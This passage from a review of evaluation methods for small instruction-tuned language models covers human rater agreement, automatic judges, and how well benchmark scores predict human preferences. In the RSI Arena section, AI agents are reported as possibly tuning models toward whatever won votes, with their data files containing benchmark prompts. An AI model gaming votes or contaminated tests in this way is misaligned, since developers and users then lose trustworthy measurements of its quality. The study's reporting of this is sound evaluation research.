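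Experts also favour longer answers. For *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three levels of quality. They chose the piece from the higher level 66.9% of the time, about 17 points above chance. The better pieces were usually longer, so the researchers made new versions of the worse pieces that were longer than the better ones, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the original 17 points. If so, the lawyers would have chosen the better piece only about 56% of the time had the pieces been equally long. Yang and colleagues add that length may be part of quality in legal work, where a thorough answer has to cover exceptions.

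A preference for longer answers could explain some of the divergence between benchmark scores and ratings. If raters mark down short answers even when they are complete, models tuned mostly on short academic answers, like Flan-T5, would get lower ratings than they deserve. But many open-ended requests, such as a request for study notes, need more than one sentence, and raters have good reason to mark down a short answer to them. The LaMini study doesn't separate these two cases. A fair test would include some requests for which one sentence is enough.

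### How often raters agree

Raters often disagree with each other and with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of answers and repeat the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

This limits how often any judge can match people's recorded choices. Suppose each person has a true preference and expresses it with probability $p$, independently each time. Two choices by the same person then match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. Even a judge that always picked the person's true preference would match only 80% of their recorded choices. The real process is surely messier, but agreement with single votes much above 80% would be surprising for comparisons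 like these.

Different people agree about as often, or less:

- The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time on which of two quality levels was better.
- In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters made the same choice between two answers 57.6% of the time on average.
- In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the raters were mostly graduate students. They agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, and 63% of the time when ties counted as a possible choice.

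Raw percentages like these are hard to compare because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_c$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In *AttuneBench*, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.23, so one pair of raters agreed no more often than expected by chance.

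Human raters agree more when the question is narrower. They can usually judge whether an answer is correct more easily than which of two answers they prefer. In the study by Doostmohammadi and colleagues, at least two of the three raters gave the same correctness score on 93.5% of items, and a multi-rater kappa was 0.63.

Random disagreement is less of a problem when many choices are pooled, because it averages out. *JudgmentBench* had about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels on each task. If each choice independently has a two-in-three chance of being right, the majority of 17 will be right more than 90% of the time. When the researchers pooled the lawyers' choices to rank the three levels, the rank correlation with the intended order averaged 0.91. Scores that other lawyers gave using detailed checklists had a correlation of only 0.15 and took more than twice as long to collect.

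Adding more raters to a human evaluation reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove biases that most raters share. If nearly everyone favours longer answers, collecting a thousand votes will only measure that preference more precisely. More votes also won't correct for factual errors that no crowd worker notices.

Some open-ended requests may have no single right ranking of answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to requests with many equally valid answers. With that many ratings, an evaluator can tell an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the raters love and half dislike, even if both have the same average grade.

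### How well automatic measures match people

Doostmohammadi and colleagues also compared their human correctness ratings with several automatic measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both an answer and a reference answer. BERTScore compares the meaning of the two texts using numerical representations from a language model. GPT-4 rated the answers using the same instructions as the human raters, once with a reference answer and once without.

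Their measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy. It takes every pair of answers to the same task and checks whether the people and the automatic measure put them in the same order or both call them equal:

$$\text{PA} = \frac{C + T}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $C$ the number that people and the judge put in the same order, and $T$ the number that both treat as ties. Suppose people rate three answers 3, 3 and 1, and a judge rates them 3, 2 and 1. The judge agrees with people on two of the three pairs but misses the tie, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.67. ROUGE-L and BERTScore produce fewer ties than people do, so the researchers counted score differences below a small threshold as ties.

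| Measure | All English tasks | Tasks with long answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a reference answer | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 without a reference answer | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The human ratings were tied on about 56% of pairs, so a measure that gave every answer the same score would have a pairwise accuracy of about 0.56. That is the baseline for these figures, and GPT-4 without a reference was only slightly better. The share of ties may differ for long answers, but none of the four measures did well on them.

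GPT-4 was too generous when it had no reference answer. Its scores matched 65% of the lowest human ratings, compared with 88% when it had a reference. When the task was to paraphrase a question with as many changes as possible, GPT-4 often gave full marks to a model that changed only "bring" to "take". On some free-form tasks, having a reference made GPT-4 too harsh, because it marked down good answers that differed from the reference.

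ROUGE-L agreed with human raters on short answers almost as well as GPT-4 did (0.90 and 0.93), but it can fail badly on NLI. In one NLI task, the permitted labels were "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". Any wrong label shares two of its three words with the right one, so a model that was wrong every time would still score 0.66.

Faysse, Viaud and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Instruction Fine-tuned Model Evaluation to Guide Industrial Applications*, are more positive and consider measures based on language models well suited to instruction-tuned models. The two views are compatible if the evaluator has good reference answers. But open-ended requests, where an automatic judge would save the most human work, seldom have them.

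### The figure of 80% from MT-Bench

Evaluators often justify automatic judges with a much higher figure from Zheng and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, to compare six models ranging from the untuned LLaMA (13 billion parameters) to GPT-4. The results for the first question in each conversation were as follows.

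| Votes included | GPT-4 and a person (%) | Two people (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a winner | 85 | 81 | 50 |
| All, including ties | 66 | 63 | 33 |

The 85% figure covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. The 85% figure therefore excludes cases in which GPT-4 was inconsistent, as well as those that people judged to be ties. The 66% figure is fairer to compare with pairwise accuracy, which also counts ties.

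Even so, 66% is higher than the 0.50 that GPT-4 achieved on long answers without a reference. The two tests differ in several ways. Doostmohammadi and colleagues compared answers to different items as well as to the same one, asked only about correctness, and used models that were closer in ability. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer choosing between two similar small models should expect agreement closer to 70%, even with ties left out.

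Zheng and colleagues found several specific faults in judges:

- When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. An early version of Anthropic's Claude did so 24% of the time and usually chose whichever answer came first.
- When they padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 21 cases. GPT-4 did so in two.
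- GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems in 14 of 20 tests, but in only three when it first worked out its own answer and used that as a reference.

GPT-4 can also make the same mistakes as human raters. When Gudibande and colleagues had it compare the imitation models with ChatGPT, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. High agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that an automatic judge is right about the facts, because a confident tone may influence both.

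### Recent tests of automatic judges

Newer automatic judges are reliable when they have a reference answer to check against. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge that graded replies to short factual questions with known answers agreed with a person at least 98% of the time. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used questions about legislation with official answers, agreement was 88.3%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted.

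The results are much less encouraging for answers from small models. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had an instruction-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters write 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100. Two judge models small enough to run on a local computer, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), each scored every response three times.

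| Measure | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times (%) | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average excess over people's score (points) | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Correlation on factual questions | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Correlation on writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Both judges nearly always repeated their own scores, but those scores were only weakly related to human scores, so a judge's consistency is no evidence that it is right. Both were also too generous, as GPT-4 had been when it judged without references. They did best on factual questions and poorly on writing, where human ratings are most needed. Response length explained very little of the disagreement between the judges and people.

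Tiwari's nine raters agreed far more closely than those in the other studies, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. Tiwari does not explain why, so the human scores may not be typical. All the responses also came from one very weak model. If most were bad in similar ways, their quality varied less, which would lower the correlation between a judge's scores and the human scores.

A stronger judge does not fully solve the problem. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for students that uses a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. On a scale from 0 to 2, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated its answers 1.44 for correctness on average, while people rated them 1.24. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.14. It was higher, at 0.40, on whether the answers stuck to the retrieved documents, since GPT-5.4 could check this against the same text.

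The gap between facts and taste also appears with larger models. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the best judge matched people's ratings of task quality about as well as another person did, but no judge reached that level on two criteria that were more subjective. The study also warns that judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Tiwari's two judges showed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.53 between them. A panel of judges may therefore look more trustworthy than it is.

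In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models as judges on 20 datasets that people had already rated. On scored tasks, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as the models might, but they did not test this. All the models were also worse at judging text written by machines than text written by people.

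*BenGER* (2026) reports a newer example of the same weakness. Legal experts and GPT-5.4-mini, acting as the judge, marked answers to German law problems, and their average marks were almost identical. The judge passed a formal test for replacing a human marker when the answers were written by people, but failed it when they were written by language models, which are the answers it would have to mark in a comparison of models.

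Automatic judges can also be less reliable on items designed to mislead them. Bavaresco and colleagues included a dataset on how well answers follow instructions, with both ordinary and misleading items. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, fell from 0.84 on the ordinary items to 0.58 on the misleading ones. For Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, it fell from 0.54 to 0.06. A weak judge may therefore fail to notice when a small model does a familiar task instead of the one in the prompt, a failure that Farajidizaji and Raina found.

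Some recent results favour automatic judges even for longer answers. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which compares systems that answer questions about software code, a panel of language models agreed with a panel of people on which system was better 88.2% of the time. Answer length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between their scores. The language models gave lower scores than people did at every answer length, so the ranking of systems stayed nearly the same. A judge that is equally strict with every model can still rank them correctly, and evaluators can use a sample of human ratings to correct its scores.

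A language model may not be the best tool for judging long answers to general questions. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula, applied to scores for specific qualities of each answer, predicted which of two answers people preferred about 68% of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout did about as well when asked directly. In other studies, people repeat their own choices or agree with their colleagues only about two thirds of the time, so 68% may be close to the best that any judge could do.

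## When do benchmark scores predict human ratings?

Human ratings are slow to collect, and automatic judges do poorly on long, open-ended answers. Developers would save a lot of work if ordinary benchmark scores could predict which models people prefer. The strongest evidence that they can comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who compared an unusually large number of benchmark scores and human ratings, but for only four models.

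### The Llama 2 Chat study

Each of the four Llama 2 Chat models (7 to 70 billion parameters) has 160 benchmark scores, covering exam questions, reading comprehension, common sense, maths and coding. These scores come from far fewer than 160 separate tests, because 57 are for individual subjects within MMLU and others come from marking the same test in several ways.

A total of 2,104 paid raters compared the models' answers with gpt-3.5's in 11,291 single-request exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. Schaeffer and colleagues grouped the results by 55 kinds of request and correlated each group's results with every benchmark score, producing 8,800 correlations.

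Most were strongly positive. Among the best predictors were HellaSwag, ARC, the reading test RACE, several MMLU subjects and Natural Questions. There were two groups of exceptions:

- Ratings for language assistance (help with grammar, spelling and wording) and for open question answering had little correlation with most benchmarks.
- Ratings for safety, and for prompts that tried to make the model lie or cause harm, had negative correlations with most benchmarks. Models with higher scores did worse here.

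Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into unsafe answers, or that the safety tests may be poor. They offer no firm explanation for language assistance, which matters more for a small model that people use to edit emails.

The benchmark with the second-highest average correlation was Resisting Correction, which tests whether a model follows an instruction that goes against its usual tendencies. Farajidizaji and Raina tested a similar ability with their conflicting instructions and found that small models often lacked it even when their ordinary accuracy was high. The Llama result suggests that raters notice this ability, though it comes from one test and four models.

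The study's appendix lists every benchmark, and none of them tests NLI or sentiment analysis. The nearest are ETHOS, which tests hate speech recognition, and a formal fallacies task, which tests whether a model can tell if an argument is logically valid. ETHOS scores correlated positively with the safety ratings and negatively with nearly everything else. Formal fallacies scores had little correlation with most ratings. Two tests are too few to settle whether the main result extends to classification benchmarks, but these results give no reason to assume it does.

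### How much four models can show

With so few models, strong correlations arise easily by accident. If the scores and ratings of $n$ models are unrelated and normally distributed, the probability density of Pearson's correlation $r$ is proportional to

$$(1 - r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$$

If benchmark scores and human ratings are unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation computed over four models is equally likely to take any value between −1 and +1. It will be stronger than 0.8 in either direction 20% of the time, and it has to be stronger than 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level. This threshold falls quickly as the number of models grows.

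| Number of models | Correlation needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 17 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

These figures are for Pearson's correlation. Spearman's cannot reach significance with four models, because two unrelated rankings have a 2 in 24 chance (about 8%) of matching perfectly or being exact opposites.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for every kind of request, at least some benchmarks correlated with human ratings, positively or negatively. Some of these correlations could be due to chance. With 160 scores, about eight would have correlations above 0.95 or below −0.95 even if none were related to the ratings.

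The overall pattern is probably not due to chance, since larger models tend to do better at most things. But the 8,800 correlations are not independent evidence, because they all come from the same four models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. If the 70-billion-parameter model is generally better than the 7-billion-parameter one, it will be ahead on most benchmarks and most ratings.

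Model size then affects both benchmark scores and human ratings, so the two can rise together across a range of model sizes even if the benchmark measures nothing that raters care about. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, although height doesn't measure how well a child speaks.

The small number of models also explains another of the study's findings. Schaeffer and colleagues report that three underlying dimensions account for the pattern of correlations, and they interpret these as general ability plus subtler factors such as safety. But Pearson's correlation uses only each model's distance from the average of the four. Those four distances add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. In matrix form, the table of correlations is

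$$C = Z_{\text{NLP}} \, Z_{\text{Human}}^{\top}$$

where each row of $Z_{\text{NLP}}$ and $Z_{\text{Human}}$ holds the four rescaled distances for one benchmark or one kind of request. Since each row has only three free values, $C$ can have at most three independent dimensions. Four models with random scores would normally give three as well. The relative size of the dimensions is more informative, and the largest does fit the idea that one general ability lies behind most of the results.

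Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict each of the four models' ratings from its benchmark scores, using a linear formula fitted to the other three models. Most predictions were close. But with about 150 inputs and only three models, countless formulas fit the data perfectly, and almost any that follows the general rise with model size will do fairly well on a fourth model from the same family. The researchers don't report how well parameter count alone would have predicted the ratings, and they warn against reading too much into the result. A harder test would be to predict the ratings of a model that another developer had tuned differently.

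### Mixing two training recipes

Benchmarks can predict ratings almost perfectly within one family of models but fail when a developer compares two families. Suppose that recipe A uses mostly academic tasks and recipe B mostly everyday requests, and that a developer applies each recipe to a small, a medium and a large model.

| Invented model | Benchmark score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, small | 55 | 2.0 |
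| Recipe A, medium | 60 | 2.3 |
| Recipe A, large | 66 | 2.6 |
| Recipe B, small | 50 | 2.6 |
| Recipe B, medium | 55 | 2.9 |
| Recipe B, large | 61 | 3.2 |

Within each recipe, larger models have higher benchmark scores and higher human ratings, and the correlation between the two is above 0.99. Across all six models, the correlation is only 0.18. At every size, recipe A's model scores 5 points higher on the benchmark, but raters score it 0.6 lower, and this difference cancels most of the effect of size on the correlation.

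The arithmetic shows how. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is a model's score, $y_i$ its rating, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. The sum on top has two parts. Differences in size within the recipes contribute +6.6, and the difference between the recipes contributes −4.5, which leaves 2.1. The bottom of the fraction is about 12, so $r$ is about 0.18.

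The correlation depends heavily on how much the models differ in size. If the gaps in score and rating between sizes were twice as large, the correlation over all six models would rise to 0.68, even if the differences between the two recipes stayed the same. If the developer compared only the two medium models by benchmark score, they would choose the one with the lower human rating.

The Llama and LaMini results differ because the models being compared differed in different ways. The Llama models shared a training recipe and varied only in size, so benchmark scores and human ratings rose together across the four sizes. The LaMini study compared Flan-T5 before and after further tuning, which changed the recipe but not the size. The model's benchmark score fell while its answers to users' requests improved. Someone choosing a small model usually faces this second kind of comparison, since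 memory limits the choice to models of similar size from different developers.

### Problem solving and writing

In *INSTRUCTEVAL*, Chia, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested differently tuned open models on five problem-solving benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult tasks, many about reasoning), DROP, HumanEval, and a test of cause and effect. They also gave some of the models 200 writing prompts, such as a request for a persuasive memo or a poem about nature. ChatGPT, not a person, graded each piece from 1 to 5, separately for relevance and coherence.

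| Model | Problem-solving average (%) | Relevance of writing | Coherence of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 64.5 | 3.78 | 3.93 |
| Flan-T5 (11 billion) | 50.8 | 2.58 | 3.15 |
| Flan-Alpaca (11 billion) | 45.3 | 3.51 | 3.46 |
| StableVicuna (13 billion) | 40.9 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Dolly V2 (12 billion) | 23.2 | 3.30 | 3.44 |

Flan-T5 was the best of the four open models at problem solving and the worst at writing. Dolly V2's benchmark score was less than half of Flan-T5's, but its writing got better grades. Among these four models, the correlation between the problem-solving average and relevance is −0.47. Adding ChatGPT changes it to +0.21, because ChatGPT came first on both. Neither correlation is close to statistically significant, but the change of sign shows how much one very strong model can affect the result.

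Flan-T5 and Flan-Alpaca are the most closely matched pair, since both are versions of T5 with the same number of parameters. Flan-Alpaca, which was tuned on the Alpaca data, averaged 5.5 points lower than Flan-T5 on problem solving, but its writing was rated almost a full grade more relevant. Most of the problem-solving gap comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where Flan-Alpaca scored 23.3% and Flan-T5 scored 43.9%. On MMLU, the gap was under 4 points. Chia and colleagues think the varied synthetic instructions in the Alpaca data helped Flan-Alpaca handle realistic prompts, even though some of the answers in that data were wrong.

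These models are slightly larger than those in the LaMini study, but they show the same pattern, this time on benchmarks that include no NLI or sentiment sets. Tests of knowledge and reasoning can therefore also favour the model that writes worse. The main weakness is the judge, ChatGPT, which did not grade correctness and, like other judges, may reward style. A reader who cared about facts might have liked Flan-T5 better than ChatGPT did.

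### Comparisons with Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, has votes on a much wider mix of models. As on Compar:IA, visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. The site uses the votes to calculate a rating for each model, often called an Elo score after the chess rating system.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Arena rankings of 30 models with their results on eight benchmarks in five languages. The table gives Spearman's correlation for seven of the benchmarks.

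| Benchmark | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (NLI) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| XQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 0.11 | – | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| MMLU, machine translation | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| GlobalMMLU, human translation | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
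| ARC (science questions) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MGSM (school maths) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The XNLI row is the most direct evidence on how well NLI accuracy predicts human preference across many models. In Chinese and French, the correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 models. In German, Spanish and Russian, XNLI correlates with human preference, but less strongly than ARC or MGSM does. The gap between XNLI and ARC is too wide to be due to chance in Chinese and French, though it could be in Russian. The eight benchmarks did not include a sentiment dataset.

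Answer format does not explain these differences. ARC, a multiple-choice test, predicts the Arena ranking well, while XQuAD, which requires the model to write its answer, predicts it worst of all. Tests of knowledge do not always predict better than NLI either, since the MMLU correlations are about as low as those for XNLI. In the Llama study, however, several MMLU subjects were among the best predictors. This may be partly because the 30 models came from many developers with different training recipes, but the tests were also in different languages.

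A benchmark can also predict human ratings without resembling what people ask for. Wu, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort 10,000 requests in each of six languages, taken from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection called WildChat. Writing made up 30% to 45% of the requests and maths only 3% to 7%, but MGSM, a maths test, had the highest correlation with human ratings in Chinese, French and German. Voters can't have been responding mainly to maths answers. More likely, developers who trained their models well enough to do maths in Chinese also produced models that write well in Chinese. The shared cause here would be the overall quality of training rather than model size. Such a benchmark is useful for ranking a varied set of models, but a developer who trained a model only on maths could raise its MGSM score without improving its writing.

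Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute the low XNLI and XQuAD correlations to poor translation, which they think damages tests that depend on nuances of language but not tests of reasoning. Their data offers only modest support for this. GlobalMMLU, which people translated, had a barely higher correlation than the Google Translate version, so translation quality can't be the main reason for MMLU's low correlations. CMMLU, a set of questions from real Chinese exams, had a much higher correlation of 0.68. This could be because the questions didn't need translating, or because they cover Chinese subjects that matter to Chinese users.

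*Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) had already found a similar result for ARC. Across 17 models, accuracy on translated versions had a strong positive correlation with Arena ratings in all seven languages the researchers checked, including Czech, Polish and Portuguese.

### Tests made in the raters' language

Studies of smaller languages give some of the best evidence that benchmark scores can predict human ratings. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark scores with votes from its own Basque arena. The average score on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the votes, whether people judged an answer's content, its language or both. Benchmarks originally written in Basque, including exam and trivia questions, correlated particularly well with the votes.

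On average, the Spanish benchmarks had no correlation with the same votes, and some English and Spanish tests had strong negative correlations. The researchers attribute the negative results to a trade-off, in which models that improved at Basque got worse at the other languages. Choosing a Basque assistant by its score on such an English test would have favored models that Basque speakers tended to rate lower. This is a real case similar to the invented example of recipes A and B, except that the difference is in the language of the training data.

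Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, tested 26 instruction-tuned models on seven tasks from Estonian sources, such as school exams, trivia, grammar correction and giving the word that matches a definition. They also asked people to choose between pairs of answers to everyday questions in Estonian. The correlation between the benchmark scores and people's choices ranged from moderate to high, depending on the task. The paper also cites a Korean example, in which scores on an exam set written in Korean had a correlation of 0.94 with human rankings, compared with 0.86 for a translated MMLU.

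Many of the models in these studies probably differ greatly in how well they handle the language being tested. A model that can't form an Estonian sentence will fail the grammar test and lose nearly every vote, which raises the correlation between benchmark scores and human ratings. If a developer is choosing between small models that all write fluent English, the correlation could be much lower.

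### Averages and agreement between benchmarks

A combination of several skill scores can predict human preferences better than any one of them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduces a large set of test results to eight underlying skills. Over 13 models, the average of the eight correlated strongly with Chatbot Arena ratings, but the correlations for individual skills varied a lot. Two models with similar Arena ratings could have quite different strengths. The researchers think some skills correlate weakly because voters' prompts seldom call for them. If so, such a skill is still worth measuring for a company whose users need it every day.

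Researchers often check a new benchmark against established ones instead of against people. *Benchmark^2* (2026) defines a measure of this, the average Kendall's correlation between one benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field:

$$\text{CBRC}(B_i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \tau(r_i, r_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of benchmarks, $r_i$ is the ranking that benchmark $B_i$ gives, and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation. The study counts values above 0.7 as high consistency and values below 0.4 as low. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.7 means that two benchmarks put 85% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.4 means 70%.

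High consistency with other benchmarks shows that a benchmark measures something they also measure, which may or may not matter to users. For example, Flan-T5's scores on two NLI sets, RTE and MultiNLI, both fell sharply after the LaMini training, even though its answers to users improved. Agreement between benchmarks can replace human ratings only if someone has already shown that the other benchmarks predict those ratings.

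The result of such a check also depends on how researchers run it. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call the practice benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, and they built a software package to standardise it. In a version of the paper titled *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, they analyse more than 40 benchmarks and find that choices researchers tend to overlook can change the conclusion considerably. The selection of models is probably one of these choices, as adding ChatGPT to the four open models in *INSTRUCTEVAL* showed.

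Studies of this question still often use small samples. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tests models on longer conversations in the official languages of the European Union and some other languages. It compares the resulting ranking of five of those models with four outside measures.

| Outside measure | Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the same order (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena votes | 0.60 | 8 |
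| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 0.40 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 0.20 | 6 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 0.00 | 5 |

The order is plausible, because the benchmark that agrees best with human votes on conversation is itself a test of conversation. But two unrelated rankings of five models reach a correlation of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time by chance, so the researchers are right to call the figures descriptive only.

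### Ten versions of one model

If the shared-cause argument is right, benchmarks should predict ratings less well when all the models have the same size and pretraining. *RSI Arena* provides a recent test. Ten AI agents each tuned a copy of the same NVIDIA base model, which has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The ten models therefore differ only in their tuning, for which each agent chose its own data and methods.

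The researchers measured each model's progress from the base model towards NVIDIA's own instruction-tuned version. If the base model scores $s_0$ on a benchmark, NVIDIA's version scores $s_1$ and an agent's model scores $s$, the progress of the agent's model is

$$100 \times \frac{s - s_0}{s_1 - s_0}$$

A model scores 0 if it is no better than the base model and 100 if it equals NVIDIA's version. Each model's median score over 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and other abilities was compared with ratings from blind votes.

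The rank correlation was 0.73, which is significant for ten models. This is good evidence in favour of benchmarks, because differences in tuning alone, not size or pretraining, made scores and ratings rise together. However, each agent was trying to build a good general assistant rather than aiming at any particular benchmark. An agent that did this well probably improved both scores and ratings, whereas a developer who tunes a model mainly on academic tasks may improve only one.

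Individual benchmarks varied widely.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| WildBench (chat answers, automatic judge) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (chat answers, automatic judge) | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 0.77 |
| BBEH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.75 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 0.10 |
| HMMT (competition maths) | −0.30 |

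The two best predictors require the model to write full answers to chat requests, so the task is close to what Chatbot Arena voters see. An earlier study, *WildBench* (2024), which used prompts from real users, also found strong correlations with Arena ratings over 14 models. The judge and the voters may share a bias toward long answers, which may explain part of the agreement.

Maths benchmarks predicted human ratings far less well here than in the multilingual comparison, where MGSM was among the best predictors. MGSM may have worked there mainly because it showed which models were well trained, which maths scores don't show among ten versions of one model. The version with the highest AIME score (66.7%, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's version with its reasoning mode off) ranked eighth out of ten with voters. Its agent had trained it on long chains of reasoning, and in 8.6% of its answers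 to voters the reasoning used up the whole length limit, so the website had to ask again for a final answer. AIME and HMMT scores are also noisy because each test has only about 30 problems.

In the study's second stage, each agent saw the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. After adjusting for length and formatting, the correlation between benchmark progress and human ratings fell from 0.72 in the first stage to 0.30 in the second. With ten models, a drop of that size could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if some agents had started to tune for whatever won votes.

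The second stage also makes it possible to compare changes in the same model, which is closer to what a developer wants to know after a round of training. The correlation between the change in benchmark progress and the change in human rating was −0.19. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate positive link, but there was no sign of one. Two of the models show how far the measures can separate:

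- The model that DeepSeek's agent trained gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's version and only 4 points of benchmark progress. Its typical answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508.
- The model that MiniMax's agent trained gained 68 rating points and lost 18 points of benchmark progress. Much of the loss was a matter of format. On GPQA Diamond, 1,435 of its 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program reads, compared with 80 before.

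In the MiniMax case, a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would probably have thrown away the version that people preferred.

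## Which tests should a small instruction-tuned model be given?

The right tests depend on the job. A company that wants emails sorted into folders may need a different model from one that wants replies drafted. *Are Small Language Models Ready to Compete with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Jain and Chadha, 2024) compared ten open models with 1.7 to 11 billion parameters on 119 English tasks, grouped by task type, subject and reasoning type. Among the models without instruction tuning, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did best on half of the 12 task types but much worse on health topics, where the 7-billion-parameter Gemma led. Among the instruction-tuned models, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral came first on every task type and subject.

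These rankings are only a rough guide. Sinha and colleagues scored every answer, even a one-word label, by its BERTScore similarity to a reference, so a wrong label could still score well. They did not use human ratings.

### From the intended use to a set of scores

A sound evaluation has six steps:

1. Write down the intended use: who sends the requests, who reads the answers and which mistakes would do harm.
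2. Draw test prompts at random from real requests. If there are none yet, ask future users to write some.
3. Score task accuracy, obedience to instructions, factual correctness and preference separately.
4. Run simple baselines through the same tests.
5. Check any cheap measure against human ratings before relying on it.
6. Fix the number of comparisons and the rule for choosing a model before looking at the results.

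Random sampling is hard to improve on. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, proves that if the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no other way of dividing a fixed number of comparisons does substantially better than dividing them in proportion to how often each kind occurs. But a rare kind of request that could cause serious harm needs its own test, because a random sample may contain only one or two examples.

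A company's own requests are also less likely to be in a model's training data. The ten agents in *RSI Arena* had collected data files that contained 292 of WildBench's 1,022 prompts and 65 of the 300 prompts in IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise rules. Most of these prompts came from a public tuning set that shares a source with both benchmarks. The files contained the prompts but not the reference answers.

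However, home-made tests can be too easy. One agent stopped after 12 of its 144 hours because its model answered 59 of the agent's own 60 questions correctly. On the study's benchmarks, that model closed only 41% of the gap to NVIDIA's tuned version, and voters ranked it seventh of ten.

The four scores need different methods:

| Score | What it measures | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Right answers where only one is right | A program compares labels |
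| Obedience | Whether the answer does what the request asks | A program, or yes-or-no questions |
| Factual correctness | Whether the claims are true | A person or judge with a reliable source |
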